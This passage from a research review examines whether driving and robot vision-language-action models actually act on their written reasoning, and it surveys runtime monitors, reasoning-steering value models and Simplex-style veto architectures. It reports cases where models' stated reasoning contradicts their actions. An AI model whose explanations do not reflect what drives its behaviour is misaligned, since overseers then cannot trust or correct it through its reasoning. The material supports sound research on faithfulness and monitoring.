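The two versions share the same architecture. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, training starts with Cosmos-Reason, an NVIDIA model for images and text, and first teaches it to generate paths. The model then undergoes supervised training on written explanations, each of which links something visible in the scene to a driving decision. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with rewards for the quality of the reasoning and the path, and for the agreement between them. The paper reports that this stage increased agreement by 37%.

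The version of R1 that NVIDIA released for download did not go through the last stage. In *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a forum post, the user dedarrow reported that its text often contradicted its path. In one example, the text called for nudging left past a parked car, while the path curved right and caused a collision. Alpamayo 1.5 did receive reinforcement learning, and Nguyen and colleagues inserted the same sentences into both:

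| Inserted text | R1, change over 2 seconds | 1.5, change over 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.05 m | +0.08 m |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.04 m | −0.35 m |
| Stop for the stationary car | −0.07 m | −0.39 m |

They credit reinforcement learning for the stronger response. That is plausible, and it would explain why Song and colleagues' attempts failed, since their rewards did not include agreement. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying language model and more training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Isolating it would require training one supervised model further with and without the agreement reward, and then replacing the text in both versions.

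Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning also seems not to depend on the text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the text had not changed, or when neither version of the text matched the scene.

Rewarding agreement may also weaken a model's causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues asked models causal questions about driving scenes, such as whether the car would have behaved differently without a particular vehicle. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family Alpamayo 1.5 was built on. They suspect that the agreement reward penalised explanations that did not fit typical driving. This is only a hypothesis, based on three driving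 models that differed in many other ways.

### A formal condition for faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that actually produces the action. To make this precise, they divide the text into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a decision z₃, such as "yield" or "turn right". In an ideally faithful model, each step depends only on the one before:

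P(a, z | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

Unlike the factor P(a | z, o) in the earlier formula, the last factor here does not contain the images or the car's motion. If someone overrides the decision with a new value z₃′, the model must therefore satisfy

P(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = P(a | z₃′)

The left side describes how the car behaves in a particular scene after the override, and the right side describes what the new decision implies by itself. If someone overrides an earlier step, the model must first regenerate the later steps from the replacement.

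Suppose a model brakes 95% of the time when it writes "stop" on its own. To meet the condition, it must also brake 95% of the time when someone inserts "stop" into its reasoning on an empty road. If it brakes only 30% of the time, the original scene is still influencing the path. Alpamayo 1.5 fails the condition, because the same text about a clear road led to crashes with pedestrians but not with the stopped car.

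That failure also prevented four collisions, and no practical car could fully meet the condition. "Turn right" does not specify how the road curves, so a path generator that received only that decision could not reliably follow the road. A concept bottleneck with too few concepts has the same problem. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and their planner generates its path from both the text and the observations. They use the ideal model to derive checks that can run on ordinary outputs.

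### Rewarding consistency

A faithful model's outputs should be consistent, so Foutter and colleagues check five pairs:

- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

The last pair is there to catch a path that fits the decision but not the reason given for it.

They trained a small model called Pinocchio to estimate the probability c that a pair is consistent. Its training labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio itself reached a balanced accuracy of 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Its estimates then became part of the reward for training a driving model:

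reward = −path error + sum of log c over the five pairs + format reward

If Pinocchio gives every pair a probability of 0.9, the consistency term is 5 × log 0.9 = −0.53. A single clear contradiction that lowers one pair's probability to 0.1 reduces the term sharply, to −2.72.

Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. They compared it with versions trained on other rewards and used Gemini to judge the consistency of the outputs.

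| Reward after supervised training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent | Images match description | Decision matches path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Match with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

Training with Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs overall, but path error was about 4% higher than with training for path accuracy alone. The advantage came from the pairs that involve the path. On the pair that compares the description with the images, Pinocchio did worse than the reward for matching expert reasoning. Its judgements of that pair were among its least accurate. Gemini also supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to Gemini's judgement.

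To test rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio adjusted its path appropriately in 31.8% of the scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. In 7.6% of the scenes, its text identified the hazard and its path responded for that reason, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes, five compared with three.

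### Why consistency does not prove causation

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks if the judge were perfect, but they point out that a model that passes isn't necessarily faithful. For example, a model could compute its text and its path separately from the same images. When an obstacle appears, it writes "stop" and brakes, and when the road is clear, it writes "continue" and drives on. The text and path always match, yet replacing "stop" with "continue" would not change the path. ORION comes close to this, because agreement between its text and path is high but the path doesn't follow the text's meaning.

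A higher consistency reward doesn't establish that the path depends on the text either. Training can increase the reward by making the path follow the text, or by making the text a better prediction of a path the model would have chosen anyway. The generated hazards leave the same ambiguity because they changed the images, and the text and the path can each respond to an image independently.

One comparison model in the study came closer to training on overrides, with a reward based on replacing its reasoning with stored alternatives. It passed all five checks in 43.9% of the German scenes, almost the same as the model trained only for path accuracy. But the main experiments measured its path error and consistency, not whether its path followed a rewritten text. Despite its low consistency, it could still respond better than the Pinocchio-trained planner to a learned monitor that corrects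 the text while the car is driving.

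## A monitor that corrects reasoning in a car and a robot arm

In the experiments on Alpamayo and ORION, researchers inserted text prepared in advance. A monitor in a moving car would have to detect on its own when the reasoning is going wrong, and correct it before the model plans a path. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this, called TRUST, and tested it on Alpamayo 1.5 and on DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm.

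The monitor is evaluated on two properties. Correctability means that it can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it while the model is still writing. Actionability means that correcting the reasoning changes the behaviour in the intended direction, so the correction propagates from the text to the action.

### Predicting an error before the sentence ends

The core of TRUST is a value model, a separate network that receives the same camera images as the driving or robot model, plus the reasoning that model has written so far. It outputs the probability that the finished reasoning will be correct. If a car is approaching a yellow left-turn arrow and the driving model's reasoning begins with "Accelerate", that probability should be low.

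To train the value model, Karnik and colleagues had each vision-language-action model write out its reasoning six times for each scene, and kept the scenes where the texts contradicted each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then used the images to judge each text correct, incorrect or unclear. A correct text had to describe the scene accurately and choose an appropriate action, so TRUST corrects decisions as well as beliefs. Dropping the unclear texts left about 49,000 for driving and 47,000 for the robot. The value model learned to predict the final verdict from every point in a text.

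When the predicted probability falls below a threshold, TRUST reweights the ten most likely next words. It borrows this step from Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, who used a separately trained value model to steer language models without changing their weights. For each candidate word i,

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × (gᵢ − ḡ))

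Here gᵢ is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of the value model's prediction p if word i comes next, and ḡ is the average of gᵢ over the candidates. The strength β is 15 for driving and 10 for the robot. TRUST then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two candidates:

| Next word | Original probability | Predicted chance of correct reasoning | g | g − ḡ | Factor at β = 15 | New probability |
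|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accelerate" | 0.80 | 40% | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| "Decelerate" | 0.20 | 45% | −0.2 | +0.1 | 4.48 | 0.83 |

A five-percentage-point difference in the prediction was enough to reverse the choice, so an equally small error in the value model could lead to the wrong word. TRUST also cannot introduce a word that the original model did not rank in its top ten.

### Fewer collisions on the hard clips

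On 730 driving texts from new scenes, TRUST's warnings agreed with the judge 88.9% of the time, and steering raised the share of texts with correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. Steering corrected 76.1% of the incorrect texts and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. In one scene, Alpamayo's original text described nudging left around a nonexistent stopped vehicle, while the steered text described stopping for a stop sign.

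For comparison, Karnik and colleagues tested Best-of-4, in which Alpamayo writes four complete versions and the same value model picks the best. It took about as long and reached 85.9%. It made only 1.4% of the correct texts wrong, but it fixed only 46.0% of the incorrect ones, because it can't pick a correct version when all four are wrong.

They then tested Alpamayo's driving on 888 clips in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator. They reported results separately for 300 hard clips, where the car without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path.

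| Measure | All clips, without TRUST | All clips, with TRUST | Hard clips, without TRUST | Hard clips, with TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the recorded path | 28.04 m | 26.38 m | 67.33 m | 59.56 m |
| Collisions | 16.22% | 15.32% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Leaving the road | 15.99% | 15.99% | 27.00% | 24.67% |
| Passing within 0.5 m of another road user without a collision | 6.19% | 5.86% | 5.00% | 6.00% |

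The fall in collisions on the hard clips and the changes in distance were statistically significant, but none of the safety changes on the full set were.

The collision result looks weaker when the percentages are converted back into clip counts. Collisions fell from 46 to 32 on the hard clips but only from 144 to 136 overall, so they rose from 98 to 104 on the other 588 clips. That rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a safety benefit outside the hard clips.

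How Karnik and colleagues chose the hard clips may also exaggerate the improvement. Alpamayo generates both its text and its path by random sampling, so some clips probably counted as hard because of one unlucky run and would have looked better on a second run even without TRUST. Best-of-4 is a partial check on this. It reduced the largest distance to 61.67 metres but left collisions on the hard clips at 15.33%, so luck in the selection probably does not explain the whole fall in collisions.

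### Whether the car followed the corrected text

On the hard clips, Alpamayo produced 6,066 statements about braking with TRUST and 2,701 without it. The total reduction in speed after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s, mostly because there were more statements. The reduction per statement grew by only about a quarter. The measure also compares the speed at each statement with the lowest of three readings over the next second, so ordinary fluctuations count as slowing. The car's average excess speed over the recorded drive, which fell from 2.57 to 2.27 m/s, is better evidence because it does not depend on the generated text.

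Karnik and colleagues conclude that the car acted on its corrected reasoning, but the results would look similar if TRUST had only made the text more cautious. Alpamayo was driving too fast on average, so almost any extra braking would have brought it closer to the recorded path and might have prevented some collisions. Inserting the same number of braking statements at random moments would distinguish the two explanations, but Karnik and colleagues did not test this.

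Nguyen and colleagues found, by inserting sentences in simulation, that the text does have some causal effect, at least on speed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, repeated the test on 349 events recorded on real roads. After they subtracted the effect of rewording alone, changing the decision in the text moved the path by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres, depending on the kind of edit. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so changing the decision had 14% to 19% as much effect.

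The link between the text and the path looks much weaker for steering. When Alpamayo 1.5's text called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This count may understate the agreement, because a car can nudge left around an obstacle and still end up to the right if the road bends that way. But the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only 1 centimetre, while those of another driving model, AutoVLA, differed by about 7 metres. TRUST's results on braking therefore give little reason to expect that correcting "left" or "right" in the text would change the path.

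AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. As with ORION, however, changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text usually had little effect on the path.

### Better reasoning without better grasping

The robot model in *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes images of the scene and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", then writes a short text about the objects and the next step. It then produces ten movements at once, each with seven numbers for the arm and gripper. All 70 numbers can draw on the images and the instruction as well as the text, which gives the model two side channels around its reasoning. Its reinforcement learning rewarded completed tasks and correctly formatted text, but not accurate text.

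Karnik and colleagues tested TRUST on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with altered lighting, textures and distracting objects. TRUST raised the accuracy of claims about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of claims about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. Over 1,509 attempts, the task success rate fell from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

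About 81% of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release. Without TRUST, the fingers then moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. With TRUST, these figures were 14.0% and 10.4%. In the remaining three quarters of cases, the fingers hardly moved. This does not always conflict with the stated intention, because an arm that is still approaching a bowl does not need to close its gripper yet.

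The improvement from 9.0% to 14.0% could be propagation, or the text may have become a better description of what the gripper would have done anyway. The second explanation fits the share of intentions followed by any finger movement, which barely changed (23.9% and 24.4%).

### True text, nonsense and no text

Karnik and colleagues tested causation directly by replacing DeepThinkVLA's text during the same 100 attempts. Some replacements were true, some reversed one kind of claim, and others were gibberish or blank.

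| Text given to the robot | Task success | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| True reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Chosen action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

With 100 attempts, the test could have missed differences in success of up to about 10 percentage points. The robot already succeeded 86% of the time, so true reasoning could have raised success by at most 14 points. Reversing the chosen action could have lowered success by much more, but success did not fall.

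The last column shows that the text affected the actions, but for a correction to propagate, the actions must also change in the direction it implies. Changing "grasp" to "release" should make the gripper open when it would otherwise have closed. But that reversal changed fewer gripper commands than replacing the text with gibberish, which implies no action. No replacement detectably changed how close the gripper came to the target object, and the largest average difference was 1.3 millimetres. Some of the changed commands may also be indirect effects, since one slightly different movement leaves the arm in a new position for the next decision.

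Someone who corrects "the gripper is holding the pot" to "the gripper is empty" needs to know that the arm will go back for the pot. If the correction only disturbs the arm's movements, it is as likely to ruin a good attempt as to rescue a bad one. The results, 68 attempts rescued and 77 ruined, are consistent with that.

### The same robot model follows object names

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect in the same robot model. The experiments used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all share one scene and the same objects, so the images cannot show which task was requested. The researchers swapped object names in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, and ran each combination 600 times.

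| Instruction | Reasoning | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last row, inserting correct reasoning overrode a wrong instruction and recovered more than half of the lost success. Success rose on all ten tasks, by between 10 and 87 percentage points. This is propagation, because the robot moved towards a goal named only in the inserted text. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect, with success 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38 points below.

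When the swap replaced "stove" with "cream cheese" in recorded attempts at turning on a stove, the text became an instruction to turn the knob on the cream cheese, and the robot moved toward the cream cheese. When the new name referred to something not in the scene, such as a basket or a carton of milk, the robot turned on the stove as instructed. There were only five attempts, but they suggest that a false name does most harm when the robot can find a matching object.

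The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain because Trinh and colleagues' method of inserting text can itself change the robot's movement. In the one situation they checked, reinserting the model's own text changed the first movement by up to about a quarter of its largest component. This change could have altered the success rates, but it contained no information about the goal, so it cannot explain why the robot moved towards the right one.

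The two studies are consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses its text mainly for information it cannot easily get elsewhere. A wrist camera helps show whether the gripper is holding a pot, so the model can ignore a false sentence about it. In LIBERO-Goal, only language identifies the task, and once the instruction is wrong, the correct goal appears only in the reasoning. In the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, where the scene shows more about what to do, swapping names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. DriveInsight similarly ignored its obstacle list but followed its traffic-light input.

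TRUST mostly corrected claims about grasping and the next action, so it mostly fixed the part of the text that the robot seems to use least. Object names were already 94.4% correct and did not improve. This does not explain why random text cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 96.8% to 60.2% in Yin and colleagues' test, while gibberish did no visible harm in Karnik and colleagues' test. The kind of nonsense and the mix of tasks may explain the difference.

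Yin and colleagues also found that hiding the text lowered success only from 96.8% to 96.5% in ordinary conditions. They suggest that the model relies on the images when there is no text. A version trained without any reasoning reached only 93.8%, so learning to write the text seems to improve the model even when the text is later absent. Similarly, training with perception heads improved PARA-Drive's planner even when the heads were later switched off.

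### Selecting an action that matches the text

If a model does not reliably do what it writes, a separate component can choose an action that matches the text. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the robot's written plan unchanged and have the robot model propose up to ten sequences of movements for the next step. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence found to match.

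This raised the success rate to between 94% and 97% on familiar tasks and improved on the other methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills. The selection forces a link between text and action from outside the network, so a corrected sentence could in principle change the robot's behaviour even if the network's own outputs didn't depend on it.

The method works only if the robot proposes at least one suitable sequence. If the network continues to act as if it were holding the pot, all ten proposals may carry an empty gripper to the stove, and the checker can only reject them. The method would also enforce a wrong plan as readily as a right one. Wu and colleagues' plans were reliable on familiar tasks, so their experiments barely tested this weakness. They also predicted outcomes with copies of the simulator in which the robot was working. A real robot would need a learned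 model of the world or a detailed digital replica, and either would make mistakes. An obvious next experiment would be to combine this selection with TRUST.

### The judge and the delay

The figures for correct reasoning depend on judgements by Claude, which also labelled the training data for the value model. When Karnik and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge 100 driving scenes, correctness still rose, from 67.8% to 79.5%. But TRUST had flagged only 71.2% of the texts that GPT-5.6 Sol judged wrong, compared with 86.4% of those that Claude judged wrong, so the value model probably learned partly Claude's own standard.

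The training and the scores also cover sudden movement poorly. The judge saw images from a single instant and was instructed to accept a claim that another car was merging or pulling out only if the positions made this unmistakable. Many such claims would have been marked "unclear" and dropped from the data. The collision figures do not have this problem because they do not depend on a judge.

TRUST made Alpamayo about 81% slower, at 2.27 seconds per decision on a powerful data-centre processor. This adds roughly one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The value model was also trained on unsteered text, so strong steering could make Alpamayo produce sentences unlike any in the value model's training data.

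### Why the car responded and the robot did not

Training is one plausible reason. NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo 1.5 for agreement between its text and its path, while DeepThinkVLA received the same reward whether or not its movements matched its text. Yin and colleagues argue that rewarding task success alone was enough to make DeepThinkVLA's reasoning matter. They cite a test with altered limits on the arm's joints, in which hiding the text lowered success by 3.8 points after reinforcement learning. But hiding it had lowered success by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning, so the extra training does not seem to have made the robot rely more on its text.

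The tasks also differ. A sentence about braking can affect just the car's speed, and a small reduction may be enough to avoid a collision. Picking up a pot requires a precise series of movements, which a sentence describing the gripper as empty does not specify. The robot also looks at the scene again every ten movements, so it can often recover from a false sentence without correction.

Part of the contrast may come from differences between the tests. Karnik and colleagues replaced DeepThinkVLA's text with true, reversed and meaningless versions, but did not report the full set of replacements for Alpamayo. Manalu and colleagues' experiments come closest to filling that gap. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path hardly more than rewording it did. Filling the space with meaningless symbols moved the path another 0.10 metres, while changing the stated decision moved it about half a metre.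 Alpamayo therefore responded to the meaning of its text, whereas DeepThinkVLA did not when its claims about grasping changed, although the Alpamayo test measured distances between paths and the DeepThinkVLA test mostly counted completed tasks.

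## Monitors that replace the perception estimate or stop the vehicle

TRUST corrects a model's text output, so its effect depends on how closely the model's actions follow that text. Other monitors act later in the control pipeline, on the values a controller receives or the commands sent to the brakes.

Suppose a camera-based detector reports that the car in front is 30 metres away when the true distance is 20. A monitor that notices the error can flag it by warning the driver or another component. It can substitute a new estimate, such as 20 metres, for later components to use. It can also veto the planned command, usually braking instead.

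| Response | What the monitor changes | Where the 30 metres remains |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Nothing, until someone acts on the warning | Detector, planner and controller |
| Substitution | The distance that the controller receives | Detector, and any component that reads its output directly |
| Veto | The command that reaches the brakes | Detector and planner |

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), found that most research on monitors for learned perception covers how to flag likely errors but not how to respond to them. For instance, in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained a monitor to use conditions such as the weather and time of day to predict whether a detector is likely to be wrong. People can read the monitor's rules, but knowing that fog makes the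 detector unreliable does not provide a better distance estimate. The driver or the vehicle still has to respond. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when there is little time to react, and that emergency braking can be unsafe on a motorway.

A substitute can be less specific than theRoriginal estimate. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that if a classifier can't distinguish between "car" and "truck", a monitor could replace the label with "vehicle". If a sensor has failed, the system can switch to a backup and recompute the estimate.

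The classic veto design is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-checked controller takes over from a complex one when the vehicle approaches danger. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor can stop the car without changing what the learner has noticed. A veto can also enforce rules that have little to do with crashes. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts where a command would take the vehicle and rejects the command if the vehicle would leave the region its mission allows.

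### Driving for the riskiest possible state

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested substitution in a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Two learned networks find the vehicle and the lane markings. Using a depth camera, the system converts their outputs into the distance to the vehicle in front, the car's distance from the lane centre, and its angle to the lane. The controller computes steering, throttle and braking from these three numbers.

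The method starts from a "perception contract", M. For each true state x, M(x) is the set of outputs that the perception module might produce, allowing for conditions such as fog. A moving car has the output y but not the true state, so it needs the reverse:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

For distance alone, suppose that the module's error in fog ranges from 2 metres too short to 10 metres too long. If the module outputs 30 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 20 to 32 metres. The monitor picks the riskiest of these, 20 metres, and the controller acts on it as if it were certain.

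This value may well be wrong. If the true distance is 28 metres, the car slows earlier than it needs to. The override is strictly a correction only when the worst case is true, but it is meant to err on the safe side.

Nobody can write down M for a real network, so Miao and colleagues learned the reverse mapping from about 5,000 simulated pairs of true states and perception outputs. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Running it many times on the same perception output, drawing new weights each time, produces a spread of possible states.

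The detectors don't change, and in the example they still output 30 metres. This doesn't affect the driving because the controller gets the distance only from the replacement estimate, just as the label predictor in a concept bottleneck model never receives the image. A second component that read the detectors directly would still get 30 metres.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car never leaves a set of safe states, R, if it starts there. From every state in R, some control action keeps the car in R. The proof needs three assumptions:

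- M⁻¹(y) always contains the true state.
- The controller would keep the car in R if perception were perfect.
- An action that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one.

The true state is among the candidates, so the state the monitor picks is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's action is safe for the picked state by the second assumption, so it is also safe for the true state by the third. The car stays in R, and the same reasoning applies at the next time step.

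The third assumption is doubtful. A car near the left edge of its lane needs to steer right, but the same steering could push a car already right of centre out of the lane.

The risk formula adds to the doubt because it divides a weight by the remaining margin to each limit and takes the largest result. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a centred car scores 0.4 / 1.75 = 0.23 for its lane position, while a vehicle ahead that is 10 metres beyond the collision distance scores 0.4 / 10 = 0.04. If all distances are in metres, lane position largely determines which state counts as riskiest until the vehicle ahead is within 1.75 metres of the collision distance. The chosen state could then have a longer gap ahead than the true state. Miao and colleagues tuned the weights by trial to satisfy the assumption, but it is hard to see how one score could rank dangers that require different actions.

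### The 12 runs that stayed unsafe

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining six weather conditions, three road shapes and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the learned networks. The other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe.

On average, the corrected car took 2.8% longer than one with perfect perception, so the monitor was not simply stopping the car. The delay was similar in clear weather, when the car did not need the correction.

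In the logs of the 12 remaining runs, Miao and colleagues found that the true state had fallen outside the learned set, so the first assumption had failed. If the true distance is 15 metres and the smallest distance in the set is 20, even the riskiest candidate overestimates the distance. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data, but the theorem requires the set to contain it at every step.

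This explains why the theorem did not apply to those 12 runs, but not why they failed and others didn't. The set missed the true state in almost 9% of the test data, so it probably did so at some point in many of the rescued runs too.

The choice of controller clearly affected the number of failures. All three controllers used the same perception networks, learned set and speed control, and differed only in how they steered. One failed in 9 of its 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 3 and the third in none. Ten of the 12 failures happened on curves. Some ways of steering apparently are less affected by a wrong estimate, or keep the car out of states that the learned set covers badly. A substituted estimate that works for one controller can therefore be inadequate for another.

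### A second detector with its own access to the brakes

A monitor that starts from the detector's output has little information to use when the detector misses an object entirely, as it did with a vehicle in one of the bad-weather scenes. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) deals with missed obstacles by adding a second, much simpler detector to Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The second detector uses geometry to separate obstacles from the ground in readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. If it finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and the car could hit, the car brakes.

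The simple detector does not classify obstacles, because avoiding a collision only requires knowing which space is occupied. Leaving out classification made the detector simple enough to analyse. Bansal and colleagues derived how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed detection at each distance, and from this a safe speed v:

v² / (2a) + v × L = distance of guaranteed detection − safety margin

Here a is the car's deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes. In the simulation, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds. The speed limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), and the car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed.

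They then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle that they had removed from Apollo's object list. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the start, but above it there were more collisions. On real recordings from Waymo, the detector missed none of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, although the researchers had to settle 163 of these by hand, mostly because the labelled boxes were too large. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

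Apollo's object list stays wrong throughout, and its planner may keep planning to drive ahead. Bansal and colleagues describe a deer jumping in front of the car. While Apollo misses the deer, the monitor brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the monitor releases its override, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other vehicles, and the simple detector cannot compare the two outcomes.

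This monitor also cannot remove an obstacle that Apollo reports by mistake, because it checks only whether Apollo has missed something. The car may still brake for the false obstacle.

### Sending the obstacle back to the planner

A later design, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), combines substitution with the veto. The monitor sends the missed obstacle's location to the planner, which makes a new plan. The monitor brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe, so the car may be able to drive around the obstacle instead of stopping.

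Replanning around a missed obstacle requires a planner that accepts obstacles as input. The main experiments used TransFuser++, a network trained end to end to turn camera images and LiDAR readings into a path. It had no input for a missed obstacle, even one the monitor had identified exactly, so the researchers tested replanning separately, in a simulator with a conventional planner.

The monitor also uses the network's lane estimates to ignore obstacles outside the car's path, which avoids some unnecessary braking. The researchers prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection, which they define as neither feeding into the other. Two heads that read the same features meet this definition, but a fault in those features could corrupt both, and the guarantee does not hold if both fail.

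### Making the controller prove that the road is clear

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot have three desirable properties at once: being verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents in a wide range of conditions).

Falling snow shows why it is hard to make a monitor both simple and accurate. LiDAR beams bounce off snowflakes as well as obstacles. A simple monitor that brakes whenever a few points are close will keep stopping the car in snow, but one that waits for many close points may miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from obstacles takes more complex software, which is harder to verify.

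This argument rests on examples rather than proof, but Perception Simplex fits it fairly well. Its detector is verifiable and sensitive to stationary obstacles at speeds below the limit. However, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that the design can make the vehicle brake far too cautiously even when the learned system has made no mistake.

Jackson and colleagues instead have the main controller supply the evidence. With each proposed action, the controller submits a certificate containing sensor readings it selected to show that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the controller cannot invent any. To continue straight ahead, it submits LiDAR points from across the lane. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance and that no large gaps separate the points. Each beam travelled to its point without hitting anything, so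 no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance.

The controller can use any method to filter out snow, however complex. If it drops points from a fallen branch as if they were snow, the certificate has a gap and the monitor rejects it. Jackson and colleagues tested both situations on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor has 32 lines of code, which they proved correct, and the controller has 2,162.

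The controller can therefore keep wrongly estimating that the road is clear, but that estimate does not authorize it to drive. Rejecting the certificate doesn't correct the estimate, and the next certificate may have the same gap.

The main drawback is that a fault in the controller can now stop the car on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues admit that this is a problem where stopping is risky. The proof covers the monitor's check, but avoiding unnecessary stops depends on the controller, which is unverified.

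The certificate also describes only shapes, so it does not distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. A tall, thin object may fit between the points. The approach assumes that explicit evidence can justify the controller's decisions, which would be difficult for a network that turns images directly into steering.

### Finding the faulty module

To replace a wrong estimate, a monitor must first identify it. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, do this by comparing modules with each other. They arrange the results in a diagnostic graph, which links each comparison to the faults that could make it fail.

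Suppose the camera detector misses a pedestrian whom the LiDAR and radar detectors both find. Comparing only the camera and LiDAR detectors shows that they disagree, but not which is wrong. Comparing all three pairs shows that the LiDAR and radar detectors agree with each other and the camera detector disagrees with both, so the simplest explanation is a single fault in the camera detector.

If the radar also misses the pedestrian, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that the LiDAR is faulty, although it was the only detector that was right. Antonante and colleagues give conditions under which such comparisons are guaranteed to correctly diagnose up to (n − 1) / 2 faults out of n possible ones, which is one out of three here. They also warn that two networks trained on similar data may make the same mistake and pass the comparison.

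They applied the method to a later version of Apollo, which has camera, LiDAR and radar detectors and a fusion module that merges their results. The monitor compares each of the six pairs of these four outputs for missing or phantom obstacles, position differences of at least 2.5 metres, and different classes, which makes 18 tests. The diagnosis typically takes less than 5 milliseconds.

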